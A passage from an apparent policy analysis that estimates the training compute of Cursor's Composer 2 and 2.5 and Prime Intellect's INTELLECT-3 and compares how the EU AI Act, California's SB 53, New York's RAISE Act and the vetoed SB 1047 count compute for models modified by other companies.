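| Plausible range of the total (FLOP) | 1.2×10^25 to 3.0×10^25 | 1.8×10^25 to 5.2×10^25 | As above |
| Above one third? | Yes | Yes | No |
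| Above 10^25? | Probably | Very probably | No |

### Why reinforcement learning complicates the count

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program or another model scores the result. The developer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Generating a rollout takes about two operations per active parameter for each token and changes no weights. The training chips then run the finished rollout through the model again, forwards and backwards, which takes the usual six. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, generation accounts for two operations in eight, or 25%. Discarding rollouts raises that share. If the model generates m tokens for every token used in training, the share is:

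share = 2m / (2m + 6) = m / (m + 3)

A developer that discards three rollouts of every four therefore uses 57% of its reinforcement-learning compute on generation.

The cumulative total almost certainly includes this compute, just as it includes the compute for discarded synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would also count rollouts, for the same reason they count AlphaGo Zero's search.

It is less clear whether rollouts count under the one-third rule. If the original model does not have systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it does not mention rollouts. The wording favours leaving them out, because the guidelines discuss data generation separately and only under the cumulative total. But a developer needs the rollouts to calculate the update, and they come from a recent version of the same weights, so they are more closely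 tied to the update than generated documents that any model could use.

Some methods add forward passes of another kind. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point where the model made a mistake. Cursor then trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities it produced with the hint. The pass with the hint supplies the target for the update, so there is a stronger case for counting it as training compute than for counting ordinary generation.

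Estimates based on chip time can also be inaccurate. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prime Intellect used 16 nodes of eight chips for training and 44 for generating rollouts. Generation took 73% of the chips, although it needs only 25% of the operations if no rollouts are discarded. The model produces each rollout one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A developer that measured utilisation on the training nodes and applied it to all 60 nodes would overstate the compute by a factor of about 2.8.

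### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. It confirmed that the model was built on Kimi K2.5 only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then said that the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest. By that estimate, Cursor's training used about three times as much compute as the base model's, or about nine times the one-third criterion.

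Turning the ratio into FLOP requires an estimate for Kimi K2.5. Cursor's research team gives its size as 1.04 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K2, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Digital Applied (2026) reports. If K2 had the same number of active parameters, its training took:

6 × 3.2×10^10 × 1.55×10^13 ≈ 3.0×10^24 FLOP

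Moonshot then trained K2 further to make K2.5. Cursor published a chart with Composer 2.5 in May 2026 that breaks down the model's compute. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* and Build Fast with AI, the chart attributes 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2, 7.5% to Kimi K2.5 and 85% to Cursor. The equal shares for K2 and K2.5 imply that Moonshot's second stage took about as much compute as the first, which puts K2.5's total at about 6.0×10^24 FLOP.

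Cursor's training for Composer 2 then comes to about 1.8×10^25 FLOP, and the cumulative total to 2.4×10^25. Robinson's "quarter" is obviously rounded. A base share of 30% would give a total of 2.0×10^25, and a share of 20% would give 3.0×10^25. If he meant only one of Moonshot's two stages, Cursor's compute would be 150% of Moonshot's, and the total would be 1.5×10^25.

The chart implies that Cursor's further training accounts for 85% of Composer 2.5's training compute and the base model for 15%, so Cursor used about 570% as much compute as the base model did. The total is about 4.0×10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor contributed 3.4×10^25. An error of 30% either way would put the total between 2.8×10^25 and 5.2×10^25 FLOP.

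At six operations per active parameter per token, Cursor's share of Composer 2's training would equal about 93 trillion tokens, six times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Rollouts and attention would explain some of that. The formula mostly leaves out attention, which takes more compute per token on long sequences. Cursor did part of its continued pre-training on sequences of 256,000 tokens, and its rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands. Cursor may also have compared chip time or cost instead of operations, since neither Robinson's statement nor the chart, as reported, specifies a unit.

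If the shares measure chip time, all of Cursor's training was reinforcement learning, and Cursor divided its chips between training and generation as Prime Intellect did, its training chips would have run for 0.8 times as long as Moonshot's (3 × 16/60). If they also performed as many operations per hour, the ratio without rollouts would be 80%, still well above a third. Adding the rollouts and the base gives about 1.2×10^25 FLOP for Composer 2. The same calculation gives 1.8×10^25 FLOP for Composer 2.5.

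It is more certain that Composer 2 meets the one-third criterion than that it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Cursor's chips were newer than Moonshot's and could do more work per hour, but reinforcement learning often uses training chips less efficiently than pre-training does. If Cursor's chips did only half as much work per hour as Moonshot's, Composer 2 would fall just below 10^25 FLOP but still meet the one-third criterion.

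If the shares do measure operations, leaving out rollouts is unlikely to bring either model's ratio below a third. If Cursor used only reinforcement learning and trained on every token it generated, the ratios would be 225% for Composer 2 and 425% for Composer 2.5. For the ratio to fall below a third, Cursor would have had to generate more than 24 tokens for every token it trained on for Composer 2, and more than 48 for Composer 2.5. Continued pre-training involves no rollouts, so any compute used for it makes a ratio that low even less likely.

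The compute can't be estimated directly because Cursor has not published the number of chips, the length of the runs, the number of tokens, or the split between continued pre-training and reinforcement learning. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 but did not disclose which model generated them. The compute used to create private tasks belongs in the cumulative total, but it is unclear whether the 85% includes it.

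### Cursor's position under the EU rules

Cursor appears to be the modifier, although other companies were involved. Moonshot stated that Cursor used K2.5 through a platform run by Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership (reproduced in Willison, 2026). In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor describes Fireworks as its partner for generating rollouts. Cursor's training system updated the weights and sent the changes to Fireworks after each step. This suggests that Cursor controlled the weights, and nothing in Moonshot's statement implies that Cursor trained the model on Moonshot's behalf.

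Cursor appears to have a weak case for arguing that Composer is not a general-purpose model and that the provider duties therefore do not apply. The company says it specialised the model entirely on coding, but Composer also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web. The European Commission also treats code as a form of text, so even a model that writes only code can meet the indicative criterion. The Commission's examples of models that are too narrow include one that only plays chess or video games.

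Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only in its own product, since renamed Grok Build. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a company still places its own model on the EU market if it builds the model into a system and makes that system available there. Cursor released no weights with Composer 2.5, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), so the open-source exemptions would not apply.

If Cursor is a provider and the estimates are right, it had to notify the Commission, even though Kimi K2.5 itself appears to be below 10^25 FLOP. Cursor could still contest the presumption of high-impact capabilities, but the evidence from coding would make that difficult. On CursorBench, the company's own test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, 58.2 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Composer 2.5 later came third on an independent index of coding agents, with 63 points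 against 67 and 65 for the top two.

Other tests are more favourable to such an argument. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, which is close to the 73.0 Moonshot had reported for K2.5, though Cursor measured only 65.1 for K2.5 with its own setup. Cursor could also point to subjects outside coding, where its training may have added little. The guidelines don't settle whether matching the frontier in one field is enough, so the Commission would have to decide.

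Cursor's launch post for Composer 2.5 does not discuss the AI Act. This is weak evidence about compliance, because providers send notifications and most technical documentation to the authorities rather than the public. But providers must publish a summary of training content. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* listed the additional training data as undisclosed, though Cursor may have published a summary separately or may believe it doesn't need one.

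SpaceX now owns the company. Cursor (2026) announced the completed acquisition on 14 August, twelve days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect published much more about its training, so an estimate can start from tokens. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion total and 12 billion active parameters. Its starting point was the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller of two models that Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describe in *GLM-4.5* (2025). They give 23 trillion training tokens for the larger model. If the smaller one used the same number, its training took:

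6 × 1.2×10^10 × 2.3×10^13 ≈ 1.7×10^24 FLOP

A third of that is 5.5×10^23 FLOP.

A quick hardware estimate would put Prime Intellect well above this. The 512 H200 chips in its cluster have the same peak speed for this kind of work as the H100s in the Commission's example. Two months at 50% utilisation comes to 1.3×10^24 FLOP, or 79% of the original compute. But those two months included ablations (experiments that compare training choices), which can usually be left out as research, and most of the chips generated rollouts during reinforcement learning.

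The token counts give a much smaller figure. Senghaas and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on example conversations and worked solutions, in one pass over 217 billion tokens. A second stage, on tool use and longer tasks, took 800 steps, or about 26 billion tokens if each step used 33 million tokens as in the first stage. Together, the two stages used 1.7×10^22 FLOP, or 1% of the original model's training compute.

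(The second stage is less certain. The team's dataset table marks all the earlier data for reuse, and the text specifies two passes. Taken literally, this would mean about 550 million tokens per step, which fits poorly with their description of a smaller stage. It would add only about two percentage points to the ratio.)

Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the team does not give the number of steps. It does give enough for an upper limit. Each step used 256 tasks with 16 rollouts each, a rollout could be at most 65,536 tokens long, and a step took about 1,500 seconds. Even if Prime Intellect had done nothing else for two months, it could have completed only about 3,500 steps. If every rollout had reached the maximum length, the compute would be:

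- Training on the rollouts: 6.7×10^22 FLOP
- Generating them: 2.2×10^22 FLOP

With the earlier fine-tuning, the modification comes to at most 5% of the original without rollouts and 6% with them.

Attention could roughly double those figures. The model has 46 layers with internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, and at the full rollout length, attention takes about as many operations as the 6PD formula gives for the parameters. Doubling the figures gives the upper ends of the ranges in the table, 10% and 13%. The second figure assumes that the team trained on everything it generated. The team filtered out some tasks that the model always solved or always failed, but for the figure to reach a third, it would have had to generate about nine times as much as it trained on.

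The largest gap in the public record is GLM-4.5-Air's own token count. The 13% would rise to a third only if that count were below about 9 trillion, instead of 23 trillion. The cumulative total is at most about 1.9×10^24 FLOP in any of these cases, well below 10^25.

The criterion therefore does not make Prime Intellect a provider. The April 2025 draft would have, since the fine-tuning alone took almost six times the draft's fixed threshold of about 3×10^21 FLOP. The current substitute threshold of 3.3×10^22 FLOP doesn't apply, because the public figures for GLM-4.5 are good enough for an estimate. If it did apply, it might also have covered INTELLECT-3, depending on how many steps of reinforcement learning the model received.

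The change in capabilities was probably larger than one would expect from the compute ratio. INTELLECT-3 scored 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, against 61.5% for Zhipu's own post-trained GLM-4.5-Air, and 88.0% against 82.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest. Both models were made from the same base model, but Prime Intellect started from that base before Zhipu's post-training, so it would be fairer to compare INTELLECT-3 with the base. The Commission could call the change significant on those grounds, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

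INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when training stopped, and the team planned to continue training. Reaching a third on the same cluster would take eight to sixteen months of reinforcement learning, even if every rollout were full length. The eight-month figure assumes that attention doubles the compute.

### How many modifiers meet the criterion

Composer 2 appears to meet the criterion by a wide margin. It came eight months after the Commission wrote that few modifications might currently do so. Composer 2.5 followed within two months, and Cursor used nearly twice as much of its own compute on it as on Composer 2.

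Three models from two companies are too few to show how common such modifications are. Digital Applied describes Robinson's ratio as the first public figure for a product built this way, which suggests that other companies in Cursor's position had not disclosed theirs. Cursor had a reason to stress its own contribution, because it was answering complaints that it had not named the base model. Pistillo and Villalobos's figure for typical fine-tuning implies that nearly all modified models on Hugging Face are far below a third.

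A company with substantial revenue can afford to use a third of Kimi K2.5's compute, about 2×10^24 FLOP, which costs around $2 million at the price per operation that Pistillo and Villalobos use. Data used to be a bigger obstacle, since ordinary continued training would need about 10 trillion tokens to use that much compute. Reinforcement learning needs less outside data because the model generates most of the text it trains on. But if rollouts don't count toward the third, a company can also do more reinforcement learning before it becomes a provider.

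The best-funded modifiers may not remain modifiers for long, however. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. That would be about 4×10^26 FLOP if the comparison is with Composer 2.5. In July 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported on the first SpaceXAI model trained with Cursor, but it is not clear whether this was the model Cursor had announced. A company that pre-trains its own model is that model's provider from the start, so the one-third rule for modifications does not apply. The number of modifiers above the one-third threshold could therefore stay small even as companies like Cursor use far more compute.

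## How California and New York count the compute of an earlier model

At an estimated 4.0×10^25 FLOP, Composer 2.5 is well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below California and New York's threshold of 10^26 operations. A somewhat larger model of the same kind might exceed the states' threshold only if Cursor had to count the compute Moonshot used to train the original weights. The EU's cumulative total includes such compute. Both state laws refer to "the original training run", but it is unclear whether that includes a run by another company.

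### The two definitions in SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes "the original training run" and later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

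This is clear enough when one company does all the training. If a developer trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and later adds 3×10^25, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the model is a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two state laws, makes the same point about further training after a pre-training run that fell below the threshold.

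The rule is less clear when another company did the 8×10^25 operations of training. "The developer" is whoever makes the modifications, but the clause doesn't specify who carried out the original run, and "a preceding foundation model" could be another company's. The definition therefore seems broad enough to include that company's training.

SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers, though. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who also "has used, or intends to use," enough computing power on it to meet the technical specifications in the model definition. A company that downloads weights did not itself use the compute that produced them.

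A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

### Whose compute counts

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks a developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model apparently has to count the base model's pre-training. In support, he quotes the phrase "pre-training, fine-tuning", which is not in the enacted text, though the text's phrase "the original training run" would support his argument about as well. He does not discuss the condition about compute the person has used. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 expanded compliance guide for frontier AI developers* also omits that condition when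 it defines a frontier developer by cumulative compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the threshold cumulative too, but its description of the threshold doesn't specify whose compute counts.

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter article from before the bill passed, argues the opposite, that only the person's own compute counts, so a company that customises someone else's model has no duties. A reader objected in the comments that the model definition includes the original training run, and asked why that wouldn't apply to someone fine-tuning a model.

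The enacted text supports the newsletter's case slightly more than the draft it quotes. The draft defined a frontier developer as someone who had trained a "foundation model" using the required compute, so the compute condition was needed to set the size. The enacted version refers to a "frontier model", which is above 10^26 operations by definition. This makes the condition redundant unless it has another purpose, and courts usually try to give every phrase one. It could restrict the count to the person's own compute, but it could also be there to cover unfinished training, since it includes compute the person "intends to use".

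Those who would count the earlier run also argue that the "technical specifications" in the model definition can be read to include its counting rule, which covers the original run. That rule is for calculating the compute behind the model, but it doesn't mean the second company used that compute. Counting only the company's own compute fits the wording better, though neither side cites a court ruling or official guidance.

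Counting the earlier run would also have an awkward result, because SB 53 sets no minimum size for a modification. A company could become a frontier developer by taking a model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations and fine-tuning it with 10^22. The phrase "other material modifications" suggests that the fine-tuning must be material too, but the law sets no threshold for this. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and might qualify by fine-tuning one for customer service. The Qwen model would have to have been trained with close to or more than 10^26 operations, which neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check because Alibaba has not disclosed its compute. The European Commission provides substitute figures for such cases, but SB 53 does not.

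If only a company's own compute counts, companies could avoid the law by building on open weights. Curl names Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI as developers that could then deploy models near the frontier with little oversight. So far, the counting rule probably makes no difference for Cursor's published models. Even the top of the plausible range for Composer 2.5, 5.2×10^25 FLOP including Moonshot's compute, is only about half the California threshold.

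Inherited compute could still matter to a company that is already a frontier developer because it trained another model itself. Such a company must publish a transparency report for any new frontier model it deploys, and the definition of a frontier model does not depend on who used the compute. If the company released a modified version of someone else's model, and the original training and the modification together used 1.1×10^26 operations, it would apparently need to publish a report for that model too.

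California's SB 53 fits upcycling fairly well, since the dense run is the original training run and the conversion is a material modification. It doesn't fit a merge of unrelated models, because the clause refers to one original run and one preceding model. If a company averaged two models trained with 6×10^25 operations each, SB 53 would not clearly require it to add the two runs. The company would also hardly have "trained" a model, since it only averaged weights. The law gives no formula for MoE models either, but active parameters are again the right basis for counting compute.

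California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Curl writes that the department can update the definition of a frontier model itself, but under the text in AGORA it can only send recommendations to the Legislature. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it. This favours counting only the company's own compute, because a company can plan that but may never find out how much another developer used.

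Curl would prefer a compromise in which the state counts all the compute behind a model, but only companies with a substantial AI development business can be frontier developers. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Someone would have to decide what counts as substantial, and the compromise would not supply the missing compute figures.

### New York's two versions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed a considerably different replacement text on 27 March 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers do not yet have to comply.

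The definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word. They include both the original training run and the condition about compute the person has used, so the same disagreement arises in New York. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the Act covers them, but this doesn't settle whose compute they should count.

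New York may be able to answer the question sooner than California. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with rulemaking power that Cooley describes as broad, with no similar grant in SB 53. A rule could probably clarify what it means for a person to have "used" compute, but adding a minimum size for modifications might need new legislation.

The version signed in December 2025 had no clause on fine-tuning, but it did cover distilled models. According to the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a model was a frontier model in either of two cases:

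- its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute;
- its developer distilled it from such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

Under this rule, a student of a qualifying teacher was also a frontier model if it cost enough, but the teacher's compute was not counted as the student's. A student that cost $6 million qualified, while one that cost $4 million did not, however capable it was.

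Even so, few companies would have acquired duties by distilling another company's model. The duties applied only to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on such a distillation would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The rule mainly affected companies that distilled their own large models.

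A company could take on the duties without training anything only if it acquired the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model and the seller kept none of them. It then became the model's large developer. Releasing open weights would not normally meet that test. The new definition of a large frontier developer has no equivalent provision.

A student that starts from random weights is not a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's training compute probably doesn't count towards the student's total. The replacement text supports this reading because it drops the explicit rule on distilled models. The EU also leaves out the teacher's training compute.

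Curl worries that a developer could train a large teacher and distil it into a smaller model that has frontier capabilities but falls outside the law. He suggests that officials may need to count the teacher's compute. The loophole is narrower if the same company trained both models, since a teacher above 10^26 operations makes that company a frontier developer even if it never releases the teacher. If the company is large enough, its framework must also cover risks from using the teacher internally. But the student would need no transparency report, and a company that distilled someone else's teacher would have no duties.

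### The explicit rule in SB 1047

The California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had a much clearer rule for modified models. Its final text applied to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version became a new covered model only if its base was already covered and the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then took on a developer's duties.

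With less fine-tuning than that, the result could be a "covered model derivative". The original developer had to test whether derivatives of its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it. (The drafting was untidy at the boundary. Fine-tuning with exactly 3×10^25 operations, at the required cost, fitted both definitions.)

The bill did not add the base's compute to the modifier's. As Pistillo and Villalobos point out, fine-tuning appears not to have counted if the base was below 10^26, because the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a model that was already covered, or of a derivative of one. A developer could have stopped training just short of the threshold and continued later.

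Under an earlier amendment, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a model was no longer a derivative once its fine-tuning took more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. This relative threshold resembles the EU's one-third criterion. The final bill instead used a fixed amount. It equals 30% of the training compute of a base model that just passes 10^26, but only 3% for one trained with 10^27, so modifiers would have reached it more easily as models grew.

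A May 2024 draft included models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well on benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. This might have covered a strong modified model regardless of how two companies divided the training, but a company would have had to predict the model's benchmark results.

### One model under each law

Suppose one company trains a base model with 8×10^25 operations, and an unrelated company trains it further with 3×10^25. The combined total is 1.1×10^26.

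| Law | Compute that decides the result | Is the second company covered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, if the earlier run counts | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |
| SB 53, if only its own compute counts | 3×10^25 | No |
| RAISE Act from January 2027 | Either of the above | Same uncertainty |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Cost of the final run, about $30 million | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The base's 8×10^25, which is below 10^26 | No |
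| EU AI Act and guidelines | 37.5% of a base above 10^25 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |

The $30 million estimate uses Pistillo and Villalobos's price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations. The first version of the RAISE Act set its main cost threshold at $100 million and counted only the final training run, so the second company would have been well below it. The EU result assumes that the base is classified as a model with systemic risk, as its compute suggests.

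If only a company's own compute counts, neither company in the example is a frontier developer in California or New York, even though the finished model exceeds 10^26 operations. Together, the two companies could use almost 2×10^26 operations on a model this way, each staying just below the threshold.

With a larger base of 1.2×10^26, SB 1047 would have treated the modified model as a new covered model. Under the two current state laws, the first company would be a frontier developer, but the second company's position would still depend on whose compute counts. *More on SB 53* raises the concern that the first company might then have to update its transparency report whenever an outsider substantially modifies its model. The enacted text ties the report to a frontier developer's own deployment, so the first company probably wouldn't owe a report for a version that only the second company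 deploys.
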